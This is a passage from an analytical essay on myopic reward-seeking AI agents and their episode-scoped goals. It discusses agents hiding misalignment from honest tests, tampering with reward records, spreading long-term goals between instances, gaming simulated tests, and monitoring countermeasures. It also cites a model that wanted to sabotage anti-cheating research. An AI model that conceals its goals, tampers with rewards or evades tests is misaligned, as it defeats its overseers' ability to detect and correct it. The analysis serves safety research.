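A shared-number agent is harder to test before episode 17. If developers offer it a large R_5 for misbehaving in episode 5, it gains nothing by accepting. If accepting would also lead them to tighten the grader before episode 17, it loses something, so it refuses and looks well behaved. Developers who suspect a shared-number goal and know the number have one advantage over people who test a schemer, because they know to offer extra points on R_17. They still don't know how many points to offer. If the agent is protecting the grader flaw worth 4 points, it will reveal the flaw only for more than 4. It therefore has to weigh present against future gains, which Carlsmith says a current-episode seeker can skip.

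In episode 17 the agent accepts an honest test as readily as an indexical agent would. After episode 17, neither exposure nor anything the developers offer can affect its goal, so it might answer a question about that goal truthfully or falsely.

All of this assumes the agent believes the offer. Mallen thinks it may well not, because developers could interrupt the agent as soon as it misbehaves and train against what it did. A reputation for honesty would make the offer more believable. Training the model to behave well in honest tests would make it less believable, since the model may just learn to disbelieve such tests. Carlsmith adds that if a model cares about having its behaviour reinforced, a test that ends with training against the behaviour doesn't offer the model what it wants.

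*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* also points out that if developers withdraw every AI that reveals its misalignment, the AIs that remain include those that are just as misaligned but kept quiet. A model with a shared-number goal for some later episode would be one of these quiet AIs.

### Little time to do harm, and the boxed agent

For the last claim, Carlsmith supposes that no AI will be able to take over, or seize control of the reward process, for at least six months. A model whose episode is shorter than that has no incentive to attempt either, or to help others do so, because the benefit would come after its episode ends. He also thinks such models are generally less ambitious. A model that must make between three and five paperclips before 5 p.m. can achieve almost everything it wants without extreme measures, unlike a model that wants as many paperclips as possible for all time.

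An agent with an indexical or own-number goal has only the rest of its current episode to work with, while one with a shared-number goal has until the end of episode 17. If episodes follow one another and each lasts two weeks, an indexical agent never has more than two weeks, but the shared-number agent in episode 1 has 34. Six months is about 26 weeks, so the agents in episodes 1 to 5 can start a six-month project that will finish in time, and the agents in later episodes have a reason to continue it. Shortening the episodes to two days would help only until someone chose a later episode as the target.

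Cohen and colleagues designed BoMAI, a theoretical boxed agent, around how its episodes end. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is closed. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and the agent receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step. A time limit ends the episode if nobody presses the button.

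Their safety argument has four steps:

- BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximize the current episode's reward.
- It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
- By then it has received all the rewards for that episode.
- So changing the outside world doesn't help it to get more of the reward it wants.

The room doesn't isolate episodes from each other. After episode 16 the operator leaves, may act on what the agent said, and returns for episode 17. Cohen and colleagues include this influence in their diagram of the set-up, and it is harmless as long as the agent's goal in episode 16 doesn't include R_17. An own-number goal preserves the argument because it gives the agent the same target that BoMAI has.

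A shared-number goal removes the first step. The agent in episode 16 could persuade the operator to do something outside, such as installing a more lenient grader, that raises scores in episode 17. The walls and the door would work as designed, but the agent would still have a motive to influence the world beyond them.

Cohen and colleagues found a gap in the argument even for the original goal. The rewards have already been given by the time the door opens, but they are stored in computer memory, which can still be changed. The agent might suspect that its reward is whatever number the memory holds, rather than the number the operator gave. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process that tampers with the memory later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent's experience fits both possibilities equally well. They conclude that a reassuring causal diagram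 doesn't prove that the agent will behave well.

Their solution is to make the agent, BoMAI, prefer models of the world that need less memory. Before seeing any evidence, BoMAI gives each model a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the amount of memory the model needs to predict what happens within an episode. If β is 0.5, a model that needs ten more cells of memory than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. Predicting rewards that depend on outside events should take more memory than predicting what happens in the room. They proved that, if the harmful models do need more memory than the true one, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

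The proof covers long-run behavior, assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and applies to an algorithm that needs too much computation to run. Only an informal argument covers the early period, and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) repeats it. The argument is that the agent should learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make dangerous plans, and that this belief is enough to keep it unambitious.

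The memory penalty wouldn't stop a shared-number agent in episode 16 from influencing R_17. It discourages models in which the outside world changes *during* an episode, but it doesn't limit the memory they use for changes *between* episodes, and the agent would influence R_17 through those changes.

### After episode 17

After episode 17 ends, a shared-number agent's incentives depend on whether "the reward of episode 17" can still change. If this phrase means the score the grader entered when the episode closed, no later action can affect it. Every option is then equally good for the agent, so it has no reason to seek power, hide its goal or protect other instances.

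It could also mean the number in the reward database. Say the grader recorded 0.6 out of a possible 1. The agent in episode 18 can then gain 0.4 by changing the entry. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing the entry back, and that reason doesn't expire. Carlsmith describes a model that wants a number in a database never to be edited, and points out that this would give it an incentive to gain and keep power for arbitrarily long periods. He therefore advises caution about retroactively editing an episode's reward, because this could teach a model to care about the record long after the episode.

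A perfect score wouldn't remove the incentive. If the recorded score is 1 and there is a 1% chance that an audit will reduce it to 0, preventing the audit is worth 0.01 to the agent. Nothing else affects the agent's utility, so it will act on even a very small chance of affecting the score.

An editable record also weakens the safety properties of the other two goals. An indexical or own-number agent in episode 9 could use its last steps to arrange for R_9 to be raised after the episode ends, or to protect the entry. But the agent in episode 10 wants a high R_10 and won't continue that work unless it gets something in return. With a shared-number goal, the agents in episodes 18, 19 and 20 all want the same database entry to be high, as does every agent the developers later launch with that goal.

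A designer can reduce the problem by defining the reward as the score entered at the end of the episode, regardless of later changes to the record. This only works if the agent adopts that definition. As with BoMAI's memory cell, an agent trained on records that nobody edited could have learned to treat either the score originally entered or the score currently in the record as its reward.

### When one episode is long enough

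An agent that cares about nothing outside its episode may still be unsafe. Carlsmith considers training with episodes that last a month. A model that seeks reward within the episode has an incentive to join an attempt to seize the reward process if the attempt would bring it reward within the month. It also has an incentive to hide its intentions if humans would otherwise shut it down or modify it before the month is over. The model behaves more like a schemer as episodes get longer.

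According to Mallen, the question is how long the AI thinks its episode is when it has dangerous powers. An AI that is rewarded after building a single training environment probably couldn't disempower humanity before then, unlike one that treats its whole deployment as an episode.

*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses the term "outcome enforcement" for the danger that a capable enough AI will use force because it finds force more reliable than people's goodwill. This could happen even with reward seekers, which are often easy to satisfy and so seem to have little reason to fight. If an AI expects a reward of 0.95 when it cooperates and 0.99 when it controls the grader, maximizing reward means taking control, however modest the goal sounds. The essay expresses some doubt that such an unambitious goal would lead an AI to take over the whole world, but it still judges the risk high for AIs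 that could do so easily.

One remedy is to assign smaller tasks. The essay contrasts an AI told to "advance the frontier of AI capabilities" with many separate agents that each improve one part of the training process on a small budget. This is safer but slows progress, because separate agents collaborate less well. The remedy also depends on the agents having separate rewards, since giving them all the same episode number would recreate the large task.

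Given this objection, the fifth claim holds only if the episode ends before the agent could seize control and benefit from it, and this is true for every version of the goal. Neither the word "this" nor an episode number in the instruction can guarantee such an ending. In the table, "final" means that nobody can change R_17 any longer.

| Claim | Indexical goal | Own-number goal | Shared-number goal, before episode 17 | Shared-number goal, in episode 17 | Shared-number goal, after episode 17 |
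|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no sacrifice now for later gain | Holds | Holds | Fails where it can affect R_17 | Holds | Holds if R_17 is final |
| Has no stake in its successors | Holds | Holds | Fails: wants a high scorer in episode 17 | Holds | Holds if R_17 is final |
| Has no common cause with other instances | Holds | Holds if identifiers are unique | Fails | Fails: other instances share its goal | Fails, but without effect if R_17 is final |
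| Is willing to reveal itself | Holds if it believes the offer | Holds if it believes the offer and the test credits the named episode | Fails unless the offer raises R_17 by enough | Holds if it believes the offer | Indifferent if R_17 is final |
| Has little time in which to do harm | Holds if episodes are short | Holds if episodes are short | Fails: has until the end of episode 17 | Holds if the episode is short | No motive if R_17 is final, no time limit if it isn't |

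## What happens to the goal when the agent hands work on

An agent's instructions may come from its developers or their launcher, but AI agents also write instructions themselves when they brief copies to do part of a task or leave notes for whoever continues it. In those instructions, "this episode" refers to whichever episode the reader is in, while "episode 17" always refers to the same one. An agent may therefore have a reason to replace "this episode" with "episode 17", even if its developers chose "this episode" on purpose.

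### A note to the next episode

Suppose the agent in episode 17 can't finish the report it is writing, and the grader won't enter any scores until episode 18 is over. The agent in episode 18 has time either to finish the old report, which adds 5 to R_17, or to do its own task, which adds 3 to R_18, but not both. The agent in episode 17 can write its successor's instruction, but the time this takes will lower R_17 by 1.

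If the agent copies out its indexical goal, "maximize reward in this episode", the successor takes "this episode" to mean its own and does its own task, so R_17 falls by 1. If the agent instead writes "maximize reward in episode 17", the successor finishes the report and R_17 rises by 5 − 1 = 4. The agent wants the same thing in both cases, but only the second wording keeps its meaning when read in another episode.

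An agent with an own-number goal can pass that goal on without rewriting it. Its instruction already contains the number 17, so it only has to copy the text and keep the launcher from filling in 18. The copy then works as a shared-number goal, and both agents pursue the same goal. The safety properties of the own-number goal therefore depend on the launcher writing a new number every time and never accepting one from the previous agent.

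### Distance and date

Economists studied this conflict in people long before it became a concern in AI. Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) considers a person who plans how much to consume over the coming years and can revise the plan later. The weight he gives to drinking champagne next 26 September may depend on how far off that day is, or on its being his birthday. The weight will probably rise as the day approaches if distance matters, but will stay the same if only the date matters.

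A planner who weights each year by how far away it is can abandon his plan even though he has learned nothing new. The one exception is discounting at a constant rate, because the weight he gives 1957 relative to 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was when he planned in 1956, so he confirms his earlier choice.

A planner who foresees the conflict can precommit by removing some of his later options or penalizing them. Strotz thinks this is why people join savings clubs that pay poor returns. A planner who doesn't precommit can instead plan consistently, by ruling out plans he knows he won't follow and choosing the best of the rest.

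Writing "episode 17" into a successor's instruction is an unusually flexible form of precommitment. Strotz suggests that people would bind themselves more often if they were surer of what they would later want or be able to do. A fixed goal binds only the successor's aim, so the successor can still choose the means when it knows more.

### The condition for consistency

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, allow the weights to change in any way as an agent ages. Their d(k, t) works like Demski's w(n, i): it is the weight that the agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. They call the weights time-consistent if, in every possible environment, the plans that are best by the weights of one time are also best by the weights of any other. They prove that this is so exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number α_k such that

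d(k, t) = α_k · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

An agent may thus scale all its weights up or down as time passes, but it must keep the ratios between the weights on future rewards the same. The proof shows that if the ratio for two future rewards changes, one can set up a choice between them that is a tie under the earlier weights but not under the later ones.

In the example of the unfinished report, both scores arrive after both agents have acted, so the condition applies to both.

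| Goal | Weights on (R_17, R_18) in episode 17 | Weights in episode 18 | What the agent in episode 17 wants its successor to do | What the successor does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indexical | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Finish the report | Its own task |
| Own-number, new number from the launcher | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Finish the report | Its own task |
| Own-number, copied from episode 17 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Finish the report | Finish the report |
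| Shared-number (17) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Finish the report | Finish the report |

No positive α turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so the goals in the first two rows are inconsistent. Those in the last two rows meet the condition with α = 1. The own-number goal appears twice because its consistency depends on who writes the second instruction.

*A Model-Free Universal AI*, a 2026 paper on a theoretical learning agent, still attaches weights to absolute time steps in this way. It also divides each total by a factor that changes with time, but this does not affect how the agent ranks plans, because the factor scales all the remaining rewards alike.

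Lattimore and Hutter contrast a short-sighted agent that always looks the same number of steps ahead (a constant horizon) with one that ignores everything after a set date (a fixed lifetime). Only the second is time-consistent. They imagine an agent that can stop at step 1 for a reward of 1/2, at step 2 for 2/3, at step 3 for 3/4, and so on, but can collect only once. With a constant horizon of two steps, the agent always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything.

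"Maximize reward in this episode" combines the two kinds. The end date is fixed within an episode, so the agent behaves like one with a fixed lifetime. With two-step episodes, it would wait once and then collect 2/3 at step 2, because the next offer would come too late to count. The disagreement arises only at the boundary between episodes, when all the weight moves to the new episode's reward. An agent therefore has no reason to constrain its own choices for the rest of its episode, but it may have reason to constrain its successor's.

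An agent that can't bind its successor has to plan around what the successor will do. An earlier version of the paper, *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), treats an agent's later selves as opponents in a game. In its example, the first self can take a safe option that it values at 8, or an option that leads to an outcome it values at either 9 or 5, depending on what the second self does. The second self's weights favour the outcome that the first self values at 5, so the first self should take the safe option. If it could bind the second self, it would get 9, so it should be willing to give up as much as 1 to do so.

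### Why one wording can't do everything

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties of a preference between dated rewards:

- Stationarity: moving both rewards earlier or later by the same amount doesn't change which one the agent prefers now.
- Time invariance: the agent's preference depends only on how far off the rewards are when it chooses, as if it timed them with a stopwatch.
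- Time consistency: the agent ranks the same two dated rewards in the same way whenever it considers them.

Halevy proves that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. A goal that concerns only one episode doesn't give an agent stationary preferences. For example, an agent in episode 17 that cares only about R_17 prefers 1 point in episode 17 to 10 points in episode 18, but is indifferent if both rewards come one episode later. No wording of such a goal can therefore make it both time-invariant and time-consistent. The indexical goal is time-invariant, since every agent treats its own episode as the one that counts, while the shared-number goal is time-consistent.

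Halevy also found that people can be time-consistent without making stationary choices. Students chose between a payment and a slightly larger one a week later, then faced a similar choice some weeks afterwards. More than half were time-consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices.

Losing stationarity does little harm. The philosopher Schwarz describes someone who wants wine on day 10 in particular. This preference violates stationarity but is time-consistent, because the person never disagrees with their later self about day 10. Time consistency is more intuitively appealing than stationarity, and an agent that reflects on its own goal might want it.

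### Freezing a goal or rewinding it

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai (2011) argues that an agent with indexical values would change them if it could. He imagines an agent that starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation, so it ends up caring only about itself. It can then best serve its current values by becoming an agent with a fixed copy of them, because further observations would otherwise keep changing what it cares about.

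The discussion under Dai's post contains a simpler case. An egoist is about to be copied, after which one copy will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Beforehand, the egoist wants the chooser to pick the 2 units, since it regards both copies as its future self. The chooser, if it is still an egoist, will take the 1 unit. So the egoist would like to become some other kind of agent before it is copied.

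Applied to episodes, Dai's argument suggests that an agent told to serve "this episode" will want to fix its goal on R_17 after it reads the label "17". But Dai also describes another repair, in which a person might decide that it was a mistake to let observations change their values and go back to the values they held before. If they go all the way back, they are no longer selfish.

The two repairs lead to different goals. In episode 16 of the button game, an agent that freezes its goal as "maximize R_16" presses, because that earns 1. If the agent instead goes back to caring about all 20 episodes equally, it refrains, because pressing would change the total by 1 − 10 = −9. Dai doesn't say which repair is right. So even if reflection pushes an agent away from the word "this", its new goal may not be confined to one episode.

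Twelve years later, Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, still listed the instability of indexical values as an open problem. Updateless decision theory avoids it only by assuming that the agent has no such values. One reader replied that the problem resembles hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight a person gives to future rewards falls steeply at first and then more slowly with delay, so the person keeps changing plans. Both are disagreements between copies of one agent, and the reader expected rational agents to settle them by negotiating. Negotiation requires the copies to have something to offer one another, as in the contracts discussed in a later section.

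### When there is nobody to bind

A good reply to the argument so far is that an agent that ends with its episode usually has no chance to bind a later agent, and no reason to. For the agent in episode 17, the value of binding a successor is the amount the successor's changed behaviour raises R_17, minus the amount the binding itself lowers R_17. If the grader enters the score when the episode ends, the first amount is 0. In the button game, nothing that happens in episode 18 affects R_17, so a note isn't worth writing if it lowers R_17 by even 0.01.

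The people in the standard examples, by contrast, care about what comes later. Strotz compares a person over time to a family of brothers. The eldest decides how to divide the yearly income from an estate, and every year the eldest dies and the next takes over. Each may want to set up a trust that his successors can't undo, because he cares to some degree about the brothers who will outlive him. An agent that serves only "this episode" has no such concern, so it will not try to constrain its successor.

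Time inconsistency therefore isn't enough to give an agent a motive for the rewrite. Lattimore and Hutter's definition of time consistency requires agreement in every possible environment, so cases like the unfinished report make the indexical goal time-inconsistent even for an agent that never meets one. For the motive to exist, a later agent must also be able to affect the earlier agent's reward. Developers can largely remove this motive by making each score final before the next episode begins.

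The reply has two limits. First, an agent that gains nothing from writing a note also has no reason to avoid writing one if doing so doesn't lower its reward, so its behaviour again depends on how it breaks ties. Second, many current systems hand work on *during* an episode, before the reward is settled.

### Summaries, sub-agents and memory files

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, some systems replace most of the text with a summary, often written by the model, and continue from it. Developers call this compaction. Agents can also start copies of themselves as sub-agents to do part of a task, and some keep memory files that later sessions can read.

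If one reward covers the whole task, all of these context windows and sub-agents belong to the same episode under Mallen's definition, so "this episode" refers to the same episode for each of them. But a copy that begins with a summary could mistakenly take "this episode" to mean the stretch since the summary, and a sub-agent could take it to mean its own short session.

"My reward" is no clearer. According to *The Artificial Self*, an essay on how AI systems understand their own identity, an AI's "I" could refer to the weights, a persona, a single conversation, a model together with its tools and memory, a line of successive models, or all the instances running at once. The essay reports that telling an AI to adopt a different one of these identities can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal. With an identifier such as "the score recorded for attempt 7f3a-02", a reader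 can tell which score is meant without knowing what "I" refers to.

A sub-agent sometimes has its own reward, separate from the parent's. Suppose an agent asks a sub-agent to write tests for a program. A grader would give the sub-agent 0.9 for a quick set of tests and 0.7 for a thorough one, but the thorough tests would raise the parent's score by 0.3. A sub-agent told to maximize reward in "this episode" writes the quick tests, while one told to maximize the score for the parent's attempt writes the thorough ones. Even a parent whose objective covers only its own episode therefore has a reason to use the fixed wording, because the parent's reward has not yet been settled when the sub-agent acts.

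Meinke thinks training of this kind could give models goals that go beyond a single instance. An agent that sends out copies of itself, or has to stay coherent through several rounds of compaction, has an incentive to identify with the other instances. That could favour what he calls a non-indexical "meta-goal" that they all share. He accepts that training in which agents compete could have the opposite effect, but expects that cooperative training is currently much more common.

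He also cites, as mild evidence, an experiment in which a model came to value reward through cheating on its tasks. The model wanted to sabotage research against such cheating so that future instances could get reward easily. An agent that cared only about its own episode wouldn't have had that motive.

Meinke argues from incentives but doesn't measure how strong they are. If the instances that cooperate in training all share one reward, then "maximize the score for this attempt" explains their cooperation as well as "maximize reward for all instances of me" does. Training rewards the two goals equally until an instance can help another instance whose reward is separate. The argument does establish that successful cooperation between copies is no evidence that a model's goal stops at the end of the episode.

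Memory files cause another problem because they outlast the attempt. A fixed identifier is useful in a summary the agent reads during the same attempt. But if the line containing it stays in a memory file, an agent in a later episode may read it as a current instruction. That agent then has a shared-number goal for a past episode, which gives it a reason to tamper with the record if the score isn't final.

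Developers can have the launcher supply the goal again in each episode and mark any goal found in a memory file as expired once the grader has entered the score. Fixed identifiers help because a simple search will find notes that mention finished attempts. A search for "this episode" wouldn't show which episode the writer meant.

### How a longer-term goal could spread

A myopic agent's lack of interest in its successors may itself be a weakness. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Redwood Research, May 2026), Mallen argues that myopic motives could give way to ambitious ones while a system is in use. One instance acquiring a long-term goal would be enough. This could happen by chance, because someone gave the instance a very ambitious task, or because the instance noticed that it was earning no reward in deployment and started to reflect on its goals.

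An instance with a long-term goal benefits from having more instances work towards it, so it has a reason to spread the goal through memory files, chat channels or shared code. A goal such as "maximize current reward" gives an instance much less reason to protect or extend its influence. Mallen therefore expects long-term goals to prevail where both kinds are present. His example of a trait spreading this way is the period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X.

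Whether such a goal spreads depends on how often it passes from one instance to another. Suppose each instance that has the goal passes it on to an average of 1.2 instances in the next round. One instance then becomes about 38 after 20 rounds. If the average is 0.8, the expected number after 20 rounds is about 0.01, and the goal will almost certainly have died out. To stop the spread, developers have to keep the average below 1, but they don't have to block every transmission.

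The indexical wording offers some protection, because an agent that copies it into other episodes only creates agents that pursue their own episodes' reward. A shared-number agent before episode 17 has a reason to spread its goal. In the investment game, each earlier agent can add 0.5 to R_17 by lowering its own episode's reward. If the agents in episodes 13 to 16 have indexical goals, an agent in episode 12 that replaces those goals with its own raises R_17 by 4 × 0.5 = 2. The agent loses this motive once R_17 is final, but an instance with an open-ended goal never does.

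Mallen presents his argument as speculation about future systems, and one step is open to doubt. A firmly myopic agent has no reason to obey a note urging it to work for some distant end, since obeying doesn't raise its reward. For the goal to spread, reading the note has to change what the agent wants, or the note's writer has to offer it something. Current models do pick up goals and personas from the text in their context, so a note could plausibly change what an agent wants.

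As countermeasures, Mallen recommends limiting the channels that instances can use to exchange messages humans can't read. He also proposes monitors that keep no memory between checks and might see only a paraphrase of what the other instances wrote. Finally, he suggests auditing models throughout deployment, since a test before release can't detect a goal that an instance acquires afterwards.

He also suggests a new kind of safety test for studying how a goal spreads. Researchers usually test safeguards by letting a team of attackers control everything the AI does. In his version, the attackers would control only a small and perhaps random share of the AI's actions, and would try to cause a failure somewhere else in the system. This test is easier for the safeguards to pass, because the attackers don't necessarily control the monitor, but it is closer to the case where one instance has changed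 its goal and many others haven't.

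## When the agent is unsure which episode it is in

The comparisons so far have mostly assumed that each agent knows which episode it is in. A chatbot that starts every conversation with an empty memory may not know this, and a model may not know it either if its developers make their tests look like ordinary use. An agent that is unsure which episode it is in may act as if it cared about other episodes, even if it values only its own reward and follows CDT.

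### Two games with a hidden position

In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger show how this happens by changing the button game. Pressing still earns the agent 1, but now it takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. That includes the agent that presses, if it is past step 1,000 itself. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to being past that step. Pressing changes the reward it expects for itself by

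(1 − p) · 1 + p · (1 − 10) = 1 − 10p,

so it refrains if p is more than 10%. An agent that knows the game has N steps, and considers each equally likely, refrains once N reaches 1,112. If it is actually at step 500, it gives up a point that it could safely have taken. An observer might think it was protecting later agents, but it is only protecting itself in case it is one of them.

In their second example, two myopic agents called Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma. With 50% probability, the game swaps their actions, so each receives the reward for what the other tried to do. The table gives Alice's reward first.

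| What Alice and Bob try to do | Rewards without swapping | Expected rewards with a 50% chance of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Alice cooperates, Bob defects | −1, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Alice defects, Bob cooperates | 2, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Both defect | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

Without swapping, Alice gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating if Bob cooperates, and −1 whatever she does if he defects. Defection is therefore only weakly dominant (never worse and sometimes better), whereas in a standard prisoner's dilemma it is better in both cases. With swapping, Alice does better by cooperating whatever Bob does: she expects 1 instead of 0.5 if he cooperates, and 0.5 instead of −1 if he defects. Xu and Hubinger draw the weaker conclusion that mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing their choice alone.

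The result doesn't depend on the unusual payoff for mutual defection. If that payoff were 0, as it could be in a standard prisoner's dilemma with these other payoffs, cooperating would still be better in both cases, and this would hold for any chance of a swap above one third.

Xu and Hubinger compare such uncertainty to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it. But naming the agents wouldn't remove the effect in the swapping game. Alice cooperates even if she knows that she is Alice and has the goal "maximize Alice's reward", because she doesn't know which player's reward her action will count towards. The same could happen if a training system sometimes mixed up the records of two parallel attempts. Even with an own-number goal, each agent would then have a reason to avoid harming the other attempt,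 since it might receive the harm itself.

### What a number does for an unsure agent

In the original button game, an agent with an indexical goal doesn't need to know where it is, because it presses in every episode.

A shared-number agent does need to know. If it has the same credence, or degree of belief, in each of the 20 episodes, the expected effect of pressing on R_17 is

(1/20) · 1 + (1/20) · (−10) = −9/20.

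It therefore refrains even in episode 17, where pressing would have raised R_17. It presses only if it considers episode 17 more than ten times as likely as episode 16. An agent that assigns 90% probability to episode 17 and 10% to episode 16 still refrains, because the expected value of pressing is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1.

This uncertainty makes the shared-number goal easier to detect. Agents with this goal that know which episode they are in may differ from indexical agents only in episode 16. But if they give every episode equal credence, they never press, so one sample is enough to reveal the difference.

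With an own-number goal, the agent can usually infer which episode it is in from the instruction. An agent in episode 17 that reads "maximize reward in episode 17" can conclude that this is episode 17 if it trusts the launcher. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the label is one too high, it is in the same position as the 90% sure agent above, and it refrains.

In the game with 1,000 safe steps, the number helps even an agent that doesn't trust it. No press can lower the reward of step 500, so an agent with the goal "maximize reward at step 500" presses as long as it thinks there is any chance that it is at that step, even if it is almost certain that it has reached step 1,500.

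In his May 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Mallen suggests a policy that would make labels easier to trust. Developers would always describe the reward truthfully, at least in a designated "trusted" section of the prompt, and the model would learn in training to believe that section. Developers might be tempted to lie there once the model is in use, but Mallen expects that AIs able to learn during deployment would discover the lie and stop believing such descriptions. An episode's number could also go in the trusted section.

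An agent whose objective is the score of attempt 7f3a-02 can't tell from that random ID whether the attempt falls before or after step 1,000, or whether it is a test. So in the 1,000-step game, it behaves like an indexical agent and refrains if p exceeds 10%.

### Dividing belief among copies

Equal credence in 20 episodes needs a justification, and Elga (2004) offers one in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he receives a message he knows to be true. Its senders have made a duplicate of him, in a replica of his base, with experiences exactly like his own. The duplicate is reading the same message, and the senders will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now be only 50% sure that he is Dr. Evil, and should surrender to avoid the risk of torture.

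Elga's general principle is that two predicaments deserve equal credence if they belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike from the inside. A predicament consists of a possible world, a person in it and a time. Dr. Evil's memories of growing up as Dr. Evil give him no reason to favor being the original over being the duplicate, because he knows that the duplicate seems to remember this too.

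In the argument for an even split, researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps. They also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads and doesn't affect the duplication. In one version, Al wakes only if the coin lands heads, and the duplicate wakes only if it lands tails. Elga holds that whoever wakes has learned nothing relevant to the toss, so he should still give heads a probability of 10%.

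Suppose that, when both wake, Al would be 90% confident of being Al. He would give 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% to "I am Al and the coin landed heads", and 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% to "I am the duplicate and it landed tails". In the version where only one person wakes, these are the only two possibilities left, so he would give heads a probability of 50%. The probability stays at 10% only if he began with equal credence in being Al and being the duplicate.

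A critic can reply that someone who trusts his memory of being Al will regard waking up as evidence that the coin landed heads, so insisting on 10% already assumes the even split. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson objects more broadly that adopting an indifference principle normally means confusing uncertainty with risk. In the button game, having no idea which episode it is would then differ from knowing that the odds are 1 in 20.

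Even if Elga is right, his principle applies only to situations that feel exactly alike, such as those of 20 copies of a model that start from identical prompts and know that all 20 exist. Once users have typed different messages, a copy can't use the principle alone to work out how likely its message is to belong to episode 16 compared with episode 17, and a shared-number agent's choice depends on that ratio.

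The principle also doesn't determine how likely a person is to live in a world that contains duplicates. Elga thinks it reasonable to give very little credence to being a lone brain in a vat, since that would make most of one's beliefs about the world false. But that reason doesn't apply to someone who is confident that his world contains many such brains in exactly his own state, and he should be confident that he is one of them.

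### Tests that look like deployment

AI systems have better reasons than people to take this possibility seriously. As *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) points out, developers routinely run AI agents in simulations that the agents can't distinguish from deployment. Even an agent that knows about these simulations may not know whether it is in one. Many agents don't reason about this, but a programmer could build that reasoning into a simple rule-based agent.

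*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes how simulated tests can deter a misaligned agent from behaving badly. A simulator may test the agent up to n times and deploys it only if it behaves as intended every time. The agent can't tell the tests from each other or from deployment. Bad behaviour in deployment gives the agent a payoff of 10 and good behaviour gives it 1, while bad behaviour in any test ends the game with a payoff of 0.

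Suppose the developers always run exactly n tests, and the agent behaves well with probability q in every run. Its expected payoff is

qⁿ · (q + 10(1 − q)) = qⁿ · (10 − 9q),

which is highest when q = 10n / (9(n + 1)), or when q = 1 if that formula gives more than 1. The agent's best plan is therefore to behave well 56% of the time with one test, 93% of the time with five, and always with nine or more. With five tests, it has about a 5% chance of reaching deployment and then misbehaving.

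All the runs in this game share a single payoff, as they would under a shared-number goal whose number is the deployment episode's. An indexical agent doesn't care whether developers deploy a later copy, so each test needs its own reward. If good behaviour earns 1 everywhere, and bad behaviour earns 0 in a test and 10 in deployment, the indexical agent behaves well only when it is more than 90% sure it is in a test.

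Serial numbers that reveal whether an episode is a test or deployment would weaken this deterrent. An agent that can tell from its number that it is in deployment knows it is not being tested, so it takes the 10. Developers who want both an own-number goal and convincing tests should give test and deployment episodes the same kind of random identifier.

### Influence by simulation

Other people can use simulations too. Suppose someone wants the agent in the original button game to refrain. They run many copies of it in simulated episodes and give each copy a reward of b for refraining and 0 for pressing. Let s be the agent's credence that it is one of these copies. An indexical agent values the reward of whichever episode it is in, so it refrains when

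s · b > (1 − s) · 1.

If b is 10, a credence of just over 9% is enough. The real agent only has to believe that the simulations are likely enough, so the simulator never has to communicate with it or change its reward.

Running more copies helps the simulator only up to a point. Suppose the agent gives a 5% chance to a world in which the simulator runs 1,000 copies for each real episode. Elga's principle divides that 5% among the copies and the real agent, so s is just under 5%, and even a million copies wouldn't raise it above 5%. It could be higher if the agent also considered worlds with more copies of itself more probable, but Elga's principle doesn't require this. The simulator can still raise b, and at b = 20 the agent refrains.

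Capping the reward at 1, as BoMAI's designers do, rules out a reward of 20. But a cap can also make an agent easier to influence. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) reports an argument that an AI is more likely to act on the belief that it is in a simulation if it has a "satiable" objective, one it can almost fully achieve. The AI in the earlier example expects a reward of 0.95 if it cooperates with people and 0.99 if it takes control of the grader, so taking control gains it only 0.04 in reality. If a simulation would give it 1 for cooperating and 0 for taking control, the AI cooperates once it assigns a probability of more than about 4% to being in that simulation.

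Developers could use this uncertainty themselves. The same paper suggests showing an AI that people had simulated its precursors before running them, or giving it reasons why someone would simulate an AI before building it. However, an adversary could just as easily use the uncertainty against the developers. Mallen expects whoever ends up in power to spend at least a little on rewarding AIs for having helped them, and simulation is one way to do it. An AI that expects this might work for the likely winner instead of its developers. He thinks the danger is greatest in the highest-stakes situations, because many actors would want to influence those decisions and an AI may already suspect that such a dramatic situation isn't real.

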